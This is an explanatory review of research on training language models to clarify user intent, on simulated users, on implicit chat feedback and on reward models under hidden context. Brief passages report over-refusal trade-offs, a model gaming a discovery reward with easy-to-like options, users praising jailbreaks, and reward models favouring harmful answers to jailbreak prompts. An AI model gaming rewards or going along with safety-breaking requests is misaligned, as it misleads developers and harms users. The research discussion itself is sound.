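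In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote code that also changed everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply asked the user about the choices the request left open. The code scored higher for immediate helpfulness, but the questions scored higher when the next two turns were taken into account, because the user's answers led to code that worked.

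Wu and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3.1 this way on writing, coding and maths. They report an average gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best untrained alternative, and 46.3% in interactivity, an LLM judge's rating of how engaged the model was. The 18.5% is an average of relative gains on low scores. Similarity to the target document rose from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of code that passed its tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in maths from 12.5% to 16.5%.

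The results with people are more encouraging. In a study in which 201 people wrote documents with one of three models, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. One participant liked that it brought up "things you never thought of", while another complained about having to repeat information. CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often. On questions that researchers had labelled as ambiguous or clear, it did so on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4%.

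During training on documents, the researchers gave the simulated user a finished "goal document" and told it to start with vague requests and reveal more later, as a busy person might. The simulated user therefore always had an answer, even when it hadn't given it yet.

This kind of training can work very well when people already know what they want but haven't said all of it. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed some of the details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user who had the full description. With one question per missing detail, the model recovered 78.2% of them, up from 27.7% before training. It recovered only 13.6% without asking any questions, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

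The researchers then asked 76 people to get an image model to recreate a photograph. With the trained model, people got closer matches in less time and with fewer questions. But they could see the photograph throughout, so they could look up the answer to almost anything the model asked.

### A simulated user who doesn't know yet

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of a person who doesn't yet know what they want. They ask for an essay about a hard lesson, find the draft too neutral, and suggest "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what type of unique tone, but the person doesn't know. They read one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant, and realise only after several more turns that they want something restrained but still revealing.

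To train a model for this situation, the researchers needed a simulated user who starts out with only a vague idea. They built one as follows:

1. A language model reads a finished story, article or drawing and lists its specific features, such as a tabby cat.
2. It makes the features vaguer in stages, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet". It arranges them in trees with the vaguest at the top. Kim and colleagues call each entry an *intent*, and a typical piece yields about 27 of them.
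3. The simulated user starts with a few of the vaguest intents and writes a short request.
4. After each reply, another language model checks which new intents the reply has brought to light. A draft reveals an intent if it contains that feature. A question reveals one only if it asks about that feature directly.
5. The simulated user responds, but can state only the intents discovered so far.

The rule for updating the list of discovered intents is:

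I(next turn) = I(this turn) ∪ {every intent in R that the reply reveals}

I is the set of discovered intents, and R is the set of undiscovered intents directly below them in the trees. The user therefore can't discover "cat" before "pet", but a draft about a cat reveals both at once.

The reward for each reply is:

reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The first 250 are free, and the penalty for the rest can never exceed one point. (In the last stage of training, the first 500 were free.)

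### From an animal to a cat

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a poem that includes an animal. Below "animal" in the tree is "pet", and below that is "cat". Here is how three turns might go, with made-up replies and lengths:

| Turn | The user's message | The model's reply | Newly discovered | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A poem about an animal | A poem about a wolf, 300 tokens | Nothing | 0.05 | −0.05 |
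| 2 | Not sure about the animal | Openings about a wolf, an owl and a dog, 400 tokens | Pet | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | I like the pet, maybe another kind? | A poem about a cat, 200 tokens | Cat | 0 | 1 |

On the second turn, the dog option is enough to reveal "pet", because only one option has to match. On the third turn, the model would have scored zero for asking "What kind of pet?" and one for asking "A cat, a dog or a rabbit?"

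The table leaves out a second way of making progress. Each intent has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and every related option that misses, such as the wolf, adds 0.25 towards it. Passing the threshold makes the intent "emerging", which lets the user hint at it, and passing it again makes it discovered. This is sensible because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want.

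The reward also favours long menus of options. Once a reply has used up its free tokens, the length penalty for another 50-token option is 0.05 points, so adding one raises the expected reward if it has more than a 5% chance of revealing something. After 1,250 tokens, further options add no penalty. Kim and colleagues tried training without the penalty and found that replies grew by only about 2%, which suggests that the penalty had little effect on length.

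To produce training data, the researchers had two OpenAI models each answer every message from the simulated user, and the reply with the higher reward was marked as preferred. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on these conversations, then trained one version of Qwen further in direct conversation with the simulated user. Building the trees and running a five-turn conversation cost about 19 cents, while Wu and colleagues paid people $10 per conversation in their study.

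### More discovery, but mostly unsatisfied users

In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen scored 45.2% for discovering intents, compared with 39.0% for the best Qwen baseline, which was the same model with instructions to support exploration. The scores cover only the intents in the trees that at least one model revealed and at least one missed. The trained model also used 32% fewer tokens.

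The untrained Qwen model mostly kept revising one draft, even when the user sounded lost. In 91% of the three-turn stretches the researchers examined, it offered a single version in all three turns. The trained model alternated between offering options and developing one of them.

The training didn't help with every task. In technical writing, the best trained version of Llama scored 49.0% and the untrained version scored 49.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that news articles share conventions that a writer has to get right first, but the trained model kept varying them.

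Discovering an intent also doesn't guarantee that the final text will satisfy it. After five turns, the researchers asked for a finished piece and had an LLM judge compare it with the most specific intents in the trees. In creative writing, the best Qwen version satisfied 33.7% of these intents, and the best baseline satisfied 30.8%. No model reached 40% on any of the three tasks.

The researchers then had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three Qwen models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one that had only instructions. If each group had 25 people, that is 21, 20 and 18 people, a difference of one person between the trained and untrained models. People who used the trained model were happier by the third turn, and some said it had anticipated what they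 were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

### Does the simulation decide the result?

Because the trees come from finished texts, the simulated user in DiscoverLLM has a complete goal, such as a poem about a cat, before the conversation starts. The simulated user in CollabLLM has a complete goal too, and the main difference is that the one in DiscoverLLM can't mention most of its goal at first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of preferences rather than their construction. But people do construct preferences as they judge things, as the research on bets and criteria drift suggests. A real person who reads three good poems about dogs may decide that they want a poem about a dog, while the simulated user will still want one about a cat.

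The trees also treat every listed feature as something the user wants. The original story's writer may have made the cat tabby because it had to be some colour. The colour would then be an open detail, but the model earns one point for revealing it, the same as for revealing that the user wants a restrained tone.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that its design makes open questions score badly. Kim and colleagues correctly explain that CollabLLM and the instructed version of Llama did worse because they asked questions the simulated user couldn't answer, but the user couldn't answer them because the researchers built it that way.

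Real people can answer some open questions and not others. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater, then asked each of them ten questions about features such as the neckline and the material. They could answer, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature, but nobody needed help with all ten. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation, though some may have done so just because the researchers asked again. These results support Kim and colleagues' claim that a question alone often isn't enough, but they also suggest that real people need less help than Kim and colleagues' simulated user.

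Kim and colleagues offer three replies to the worry that their results depend on the simulation. In one, they varied the simulated user in four ways, for example by running it on a different company's model or giving near misses more weight. The trained Llama model still beat the best alternative by 6% to 9%, so the result doesn't depend on one model's quirks. But none of the variations let the user answer an open question about an undiscovered intent, so they don't address the objection.

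The second reply is stronger. The researchers tested DiscoverLLM with CollabLLM's kind of simulated user, which has the goal document and can answer questions. DiscoverLLM produced documents closer to the target than any other model, scoring 0.274 compared with 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM. So training for discovery didn't stop it from working with someone who knows what they want. But CollabLLM did worse here than the model it was trained from, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found, so the test may not have shown CollabLLM at its best. On a separate set of 800 factual questions, half of them ambiguous, DiscoverLLM was only slightly ahead of CollabLLM.

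Their third reply is the study with people, who were free to answer whatever they could. But nobody in that study used CollabLLM, so it can't show whether people prefer a model trained to offer options over one trained to ask questions.

The study does check another assumption, that users never abandon an intent once they have discovered it. The researchers found a genuine reversal, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only 4 of the 75 conversations. People reviewed only the conversations that a language model had flagged as possible reversals, so they may have missed some. The low number also doesn't show that users had their preferences all along, because someone who picks up a liking for dogs from the model's first suggestion and keeps it would not count as a reversal.

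### Practising on users who are too easy

Both training methods also depend on how closely a language model resembles a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in similar styles, and lacked realistic frustration. As a result, AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

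In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on customer-service tasks for a shop, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least like speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

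Neither comparison involved creative writing. DiscoverLLM's simulated user is not easy to help, because it holds back most of its wishes, but it reads every option and responds to the most relevant one. If real people skim a long menu and miss the option that would have changed their mind, the reward will have credited the model for discoveries that those people would not make.

Saracay and colleagues use simulated shoppers to test models rather than train them. The shoppers can answer some questions immediately, but need examples or an explanation before they form other preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time after talking to these shoppers. None of the five models tested explained technical features without being asked. But the right item was one that a real customer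 had bought or rated highly, so this test also fixes the goal in advance.

### When a question isn't worth asking

Even if someone has a preference and could state it, the model may do better to guess. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, use a simple mathematical model to work out when. They suppose that a request leaves open n details, each with two possible values, and that people fall into two groups with opposite tastes. Each person departs from their group's taste on any given detail with probability p. The AI system knows the size of the groups and the value of p, but not which group the user is in. It can ask about k details and then has to guess the rest. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's benefit is:

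benefit = n − k − B

An answer therefore costs the user as much as one correct detail is worth. Suppose ten details of a logo are open, and bakers favour either a rustic or a modern look:

| Group sizes | Departures from group taste | Benefit with no questions | Benefit with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 50% and 50% | 40% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 90% and 10% | 10% | 8.2 | 7.4 |

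In the first row, the system should ask, because one answer gives it a lot of information about the other nine details. In the second, people's tastes are so mixed that an answer gives it little. In the third, the system can already guess well for most people. Even a question that identified the baker's group with certainty would bring the benefit to only 8.1.

That last result is bad for the smaller group. If nine out of ten bakers have rustic tastes and the system never asks, it gets an average of one detail in ten right for a baker with modern tastes. Park and colleagues show that putting more weight on people who get poor results can justify asking more questions, though not always. In data on 5,000 people's tastes in ten kinds of sushi, with 0.3 of a correct guess subtracted for each question, asking four questions was best for the average person. With enough extra weight on people who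 got poor results, it was best to ask about all ten kinds.

Park and colleagues also point out that some preferences are too weak to be worth stating. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot under a tree may slightly prefer an oak, but not enough to send a message about it. They can reasonably accept a picture with a different tree. So a model doesn't always need to uncover unstated preferences, and a reward that gives one point for every discovered intent will encourage it to bring up things people would rather leave alone.

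Their model simplifies by assuming that every detail matters equally, every question is equally burdensome, and people can always answer. It also assumes that the system learns nothing from wrong guesses, whereas in practice the baker can look at a logo and object. According to the instructions for a shopping agent in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), when the agent is confident, showing a product reveals as much as asking a question, because the shopper will say what is wrong with it. But the instructions also warn that a refused purchase uses up twice as much of the shopper's patience as a question does.

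Asking questions has another drawback that people may not notice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement, such as a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

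People who had answered questions felt better understood, and this seems to have made them less careful. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't, and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52% compared with 39%). They were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the mistake was in a part they had answered a question about. It was partly reasonable for them to accept more recommendations, since theirs did match their preferences better, and they accepted more of the correct ones too.

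This makes the ratings in the other studies harder to interpret. People may report higher satisfaction with a model that asks good questions partly because they check its work less. For the same reason, an answer that people leave unchanged is weaker evidence of approval when the model asked questions first.

### Choosing what people get to choose from

A model that offers options has more influence than one that asks open questions. If the model asks the baker what style she wants, she can describe one it wouldn't have suggested, but if it shows her three logos, she will probably choose one or ask for something close to it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when people have no direction of their own, the assistant has more influence over what they come to want.

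Training with a simulated user can't show how much a model's suggestions change what people want, because the simulated user's wishes are fixed. If the user wants a poem about a cat and the model offers only dogs, the model will discover little about those wishes and rightly earn a low reward. A real person given the same options might happily choose a dog poem and rate it highly. The participants who felt that the model had anticipated their thoughts may have been right, or they may have liked its suggestion so much that it felt like their own.

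The risk grows if developers replace the simulated user with real ones and keep the same reward. They can't see a real person's tree, so they would have to count the specific preferences that people express. A model could then score well by suggesting things that are easy to like. For example, it could show the baker a smiling loaf, a smiling croissant and a smiling bun. When she picks the croissant and asks for a bigger smile, she expresses two new preferences, and the model earns two points without finding out whether she wanted a face on her logo.

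More varied options would help, but Kim and colleagues found that when models offered several options, these were often too similar to help users discover much. Developers could measure the options' influence by varying them at random, as in the imagined experiment with smiling loaves and ears of wheat. The model could also include an option unlike the others and make it easy for the baker to reject them all.

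## Corrections in chat logs: signal or noise

Developers who want feedback from real people instead of simulated ones already have plenty of it. Companies keep records of millions of conversations in which someone replied "that's wrong" or asked again in different words. Researchers use the term *implicit feedback* for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that appear in ordinary use. It costs almost nothing to collect, but researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from it.

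The team behind the study of Midjourney threads made the optimistic case. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them:

| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
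| Correcting the answer | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Complaining without a correction | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

These types describe what people typed, not why they typed it.

The researchers then had a language model search the rest of the collection for feedback, and trained three small models on about 8,400 replies that had drawn praise. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the original models had been trained only to predict text, so part of the gain may come from training on conversations, whether or not anyone praised the replies.

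### How much of a conversation is feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were more doubtful. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 were LMSYS conversations that the earlier study had picked out as containing feedback, and 34 were a random sample from WildChat.

Feedback seemed very common, especially late in a conversation, though praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

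*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counted many more messages and found very different results. A language model classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, labelling 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. When the researchers read a sample of the neutral messages, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

Some of the gap comes from different definitions, since a follow-up question can count as a request for clarification in one study and as neutral in the other. But the figures in Liu and colleagues' paper are also inconsistent. Their counts by position show feedback in 83% of follow-up messages, while the averages they report for their automatic detector imply that about a quarter contained any. The lower figure is much closer to the 18% from WildReward and looks more plausible.

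Their detector was weak. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and found only 36% of the feedback that the researchers had labelled by hand. Of the messages it flagged, 39% contained no feedback. Of the 134 passages that the 2024 study's method picked out, 76 were false alarms. False alarms may be less common now. Peng and colleagues used a newer model, checked 200 of its labels, and found that most of the positive and negative ones were correct.

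### Praise for the wrong answer

Detecting feedback more accurately doesn't help if people praise responses the model shouldn't have given. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for toxicity than requests chosen at random. When they read the conversations, they saw that people tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations were attempts to get a model to break its own safety rules.

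Peng and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which people complain after a model rightly refuses to help. They corrected the labels on 572 such cases in a training set of about 186,000 examples, or 0.3%, and trained a small reward model with and without the corrections. On test questions that called for a refusal, the reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But on harmless questions, it preferred the helpful answer only 72.0% of the time with the corrections, down from 97.0% without them.

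Users who praise a model for breaking its rules have usually got exactly what they wanted, so their feedback accurately reflects their intent rather than carelessness. It is noise only for a developer who doesn't want to satisfy every user.

### Training on answers that take the complaint into account

Because praise was unreliable, Liu and colleagues focused on complaints. They tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that someone complained. For each complaint, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to the original request, one given only the request and the other given the original answer and the complaint as well.

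They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on one set of answers or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench, which has real requests that are about five times as long. A language model graded the answers, and the two tests use different scales. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

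| New answers written from | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| The request and the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Taking the complaint into account helped both models on the short questions but hurt them on the long ones, Mistral badly. With LMSYS conversations, Vicuna improved less on the short questions and Mistral didn't improve, while both again did worse on the long ones.

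Liu and colleagues suggest that the long requests already say clearly what the person wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. This is quite likely, because the model was trained to give the corrected answer to the original request, without seeing the complaint. If the baker asks for a friendly logo and then says "warmer colours", the model learns to use warm colours when someone asks for a friendly logo.

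They also tried the simpler approach from the 2024 study, which steers a model towards answers that people praised and away from answers they criticised. Mistral improved with this training, but Vicuna hardly changed on the short questions and got worse on the long ones.

### Revisions that fix the problem and lose anyway

In their reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is good and the problem is the grading. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a model revise each criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

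| Model revising the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

The researchers next asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, this time without showing it the complaint. In Gemini 3 Flash's cases, it chose the revision made without the complaint 55% of the time and the one made with the complaint 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. The pattern was similar for Qwen.

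This is reasonable when both revisions fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it. The judge still picked that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the time for Qwen. Developers who rely on a judge like this to decide whether feedback helps may discard feedback that works.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted the errors themselves. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions and had another model make a small damaging change to each. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive users' accounts would delete everyone's. They then gave the revising model simulated feedback. When the feedback explained the fix, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate rose from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 49% to 81%. Even feedback that said only that the answer was wrong raised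 Qwen's rate to 60%.

The judge did better with planted errors but still missed many fixes. When only the revision made with feedback had removed the error, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think a judge model tends to miss errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix by itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions. Gemini picked the right revision 88% of the time for errors Qwen had fixed without help, and 72% of the time for errors Qwen had fixed only with feedback. The revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, such as tidier formatting, and the researchers suspect that the judge favors these changes.

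The second explanation seems to matter a lot. When the damage was the only difference between an original answer and its copy, the judge chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. So "Can not detect" in the paper's title is too strong: the judge can detect most of these errors under that condition, although the ones Gemini 3 Flash missed may be harder to see than average. A judge that overlooks an error when one answer has nicer headings is still a poor guide to whether feedback works, but a developer could improve it by asking it about specific points.

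### Does the reply hold up?

The comparison on real complaints is partly circular. A revision counts as a success if it deals with the complaint, and only one of the two revising models had seen the complaint, so that model should succeed more often. A revision could also count as a success if the user was mistaken and the model gave in. The planted errors avoid this problem because the feedback on them is correct by design, and there the large model's gain was 9 percentage points, compared with 19 on real complaints.

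The check on whether a revision worked was also much less reliable for real complaints. The researchers compared the model's verdicts with a person's and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a model each label 80% of revisions "fixed". If they assigned labels at random at that rate, both would choose "fixed" 64% of the time and "not fixed" 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of revisions. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is 0.08 / 0.32, or 0.25, which means their agreement is only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

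Kappa was high for the planted errors, at 0.81, but only 0.24 for the real complaints, based on 63 revisions. The low value also affects the judge's results, because the same check decided which cases only the informed revision had fixed. If the check was often wrong, the judge may have been right more often than it appears.

Wrong labels could explain the 54% result with Qwen more easily than the 34% result with Gemini 3 Flash. A judge that picks the better revision 80% of the time would choose the informed one in 54% of cases if it was truly better in 57% of them. For the same judge to choose it in 34% of cases, the informed revision would have to be better in only 23% of the cases that the check selected. The check seems unlikely to have been wrong that often, so the judge probably missed many real fixes. Human annotators could not confirm this because they found the answers too long and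 technical to compare reliably.

Some of the judge's mistakes may come from missing information. A grader that is shown only the original request can't credit an answer for providing what the person asked for next. When Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare their two kinds of answer for WildChat, the answer written with the complaint won 9% of the time if the model was shown only the original request, and 44% if it was also shown the complaint.

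The two papers also test different things, and both could be right. Liu and colleagues trained models on all kinds of complaints and tested them on other people's requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first excluded roughly half of the complaints, then revised answers without training a model, although they expect their findings to apply to training.

### Half the corrections apply to one person

They left those complaints out because they weren't suitable for training a model that everyone uses. In their example, somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That is a good correction for this cook, but most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one.

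To separate the two kinds, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to label each complaint by whether addressing it would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The label was "yes" for 47.9% of the complaints. A person reviewed 165 of the labels and agreed with 86% of them.

The 47.9% is the most important number in the dispute because it limits how much of the correcting in chat logs can be due to model errors. If a model ignores something in the prompt, anyone who sends the same prompt has the same grounds for complaint, so model errors should fall within this group. The group also includes omissions that nearly everyone would mind, such as a trip adviser's failure to mention visas. Unless the classification is badly off, model errors account for less than half of these complaints. Much of the remainder consists of individual preferences that users either hadn't stated or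 hadn't yet formed, and the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

A stricter definition gives a lower figure. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had two small language models split follow-up messages from WildChat into separate points and label each one. In a single message, a user might point out a factual mistake in an explanation, ask for an analogy with a kitchen, and request an unrelated poem. Every valid answer must get the fact right. The kitchen analogy is an optional refinement, because an answer could be good without it. The model can't learn anything about the original request from the request for a poem.

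Of the points, 18% to 19% were requirements for every valid answer, 43% to 44% were optional refinements, and 38% gave the model nothing reliable to aim for. About 30% of the usable points were therefore requirements. This is lower than the other estimate, 47.9%, partly because a change can improve an answer for everyone without being essential. Both estimates rely on language models' opinions of what other people would want, but both imply that at least half of the usable corrections shouldn't become a rule for everybody.

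Simulated users make this feedback look clearer than it is. Li and colleagues checked whether the first feedback in each conversation was relevant, specific, and clear about both the problem and what to do about it. It met all these conditions in 97.0% of conversations with simulated users and 50.4% of those with real people. The gap hardly changed when they compared similar tasks.

A model can still learn something from pooled feedback. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on their 186,000 examples and compared it with eight conventional ones trained on people's choices between answers. Their model scored 69.7% on a hard test that requires choosing the correct answer even when the wrong one is better presented, while the best conventional score was 62.8%. It scored 62.5% at predicting which answer people prefer, slightly below the best conventional score of 64.6%. These results fit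 the idea that pooled feedback works best for mistakes that everyone minds, though the second difference is small.

### What a reward model learns when people want different things

A reward model has to give "here is a pasta recipe with parmesan" the same score no matter who asked for it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents when people disagree. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Being vegan is hidden context if the cook doesn't mention it. So are the time of day and a rater's private idea of what "helpful" means.

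They proved that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks outputs by their *Borda count*. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, it amounts to:

Borda count of A = the average, over all the other outputs B, of the share of people who prefer A to B

Training adjusts the scores until each output's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, match its actual wins. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that people compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each output any score.

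Imagine that 100 people ask for a pasta recipe, and 30 of them are vegan but don't say so. The model can offer three recipes. Each person compares the recipes in pairs and always picks the one that benefits them more, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Recipe | Benefit to each of 70 meat-eaters | Benefit to each of 30 vegans | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonara | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 70% |
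| Tomato pasta with parmesan | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 50% |
| Garlic and oil pasta | 8 | 10 | 8.6 | 30% |

Carbonara gets 70% of the votes against each of the other recipes, because the meat-eaters always prefer it. Tomato pasta gets 30% against carbonara and 70% against garlic and oil, an average of 50%. Garlic and oil gets only the vegans' 30% in both of its comparisons. The best-fitting reward scores are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58, so the reward model ranks the recipes in the opposite order to their average benefit. A model that maximises this score will offer everybody carbonara, which the vegans can't eat, to give the meat-eaters a small improvement over a dish they already like.

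The comparisons show that the meat-eaters prefer carbonara, but not how slight that preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose half of all users gain 3 points from a change and the other half lose 1. In another population, half gain 1 point and the rest lose 3. The change is good on average in the first population and bad in the second, but exactly half the users prefer it in both.

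The learned ranking doesn't always follow the majority, either. If 60 meat-eaters and 40 vegans choose between two recipes, carbonara and pasta with garlic and oil, carbonara wins with 60% of the votes. They might also vote on plain boiled pasta, which everyone likes less than garlic and oil but the vegans still prefer to carbonara. Carbonara gets 60% against each rival, so its Borda count stays at 60%. Garlic and oil gets 40% against carbonara and 100% against plain pasta, so its Borda count rises to 70% and it takes first place. The ranking changes even though nobody's tastes have, because it depends on which other outputs people happened to compare.

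Pooling doesn't distort the ranking if people's differences affect every output in the same way, for instance because raters make random errors of the same size. Average benefit isn't an ideal standard either. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, and that catering to them could be dangerous. The Borda count limits the influence of strong preferences, which hurts the vegans but helps if a few of the raters are fanatics.

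Chat logs are further from the theorem's assumptions than paid comparisons. People usually see only one answer, and those who comment on it are mostly dissatisfied. Suppose the model gives all 100 people the tomato pasta with parmesan. The 30 vegans reply that it should be vegan, and the 70 meat-eaters cook it without replying. If the developers train only on answers rewritten after complaints, they get 30 examples, all vegan, and the model may start giving vegan recipes to everyone.

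Given the benefits in the table, that would be a good outcome, because the meat-eaters don't much mind garlic and oil. But if the 30 had asked for three times as much chilli, the same training would spoil dinner for the other 70. If developers instead count silence as approval, they will favour the meat-eaters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to the developer that people disagree for reasons missing from the model's data. They tested this on a mixture of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labels to show which was which. They then had reward models score pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. One version of the new model,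 using the low end of its predicted range as the score, did so in 13%, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.

In the pasta example, a similar model could learn that carbonara gets either a very high score or a very low one. Avoiding low scores would then favour garlic and oil, which nobody rates below 8. The model still couldn't identify which of the 100 people are vegan, so giving everyone their favourite would require asking them.

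## Training on replies and edits

Developers can rarely ask each user what they want, but they can see when someone replies to an answer or edits it. They can train a model on either, as long as they make some assumption about why the person did it.

### Answering as if the complaint had come first

A chatbot can often fix an answer once someone complains about it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this ability to train the model that gave the answer. They run the model over the answer twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, it also sees the user's next message, with a note that this is a future message it should use as a guide. The model doesn't write anything new. The researchers just record the probability it gives to each token of the existing answer, and calculate:

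signal = ln(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user points out that they said YES or NO only. The signals might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
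| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. Here almost all the negative signal falls on the comma, because that is where the model could have stopped. After a comma, "water is wet" is a natural continuation even when the model is given the complaint, so training hardly changes the probability of those words. A thumbs-down for the whole answer would have given "YES" a negative signal too.

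This is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model with extra information acts as the teacher for the same model without it. It doesn't need rewritten answers or a reward model.

The researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations. An earlier project had picked these conversations out because they seemed to contain feedback. The researchers also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on the same number of conversations chosen at random:

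| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest, but nobody had to label the data. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on maths and coding. Two versions of a third model, Olmo, gained less than two points on every test. The models weren't simply copying the logged answers, which came from older OpenAI models. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

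The method teaches a model to answer the first message as if it had already read the second. That works when the model broke a stated condition, as with the question about water.

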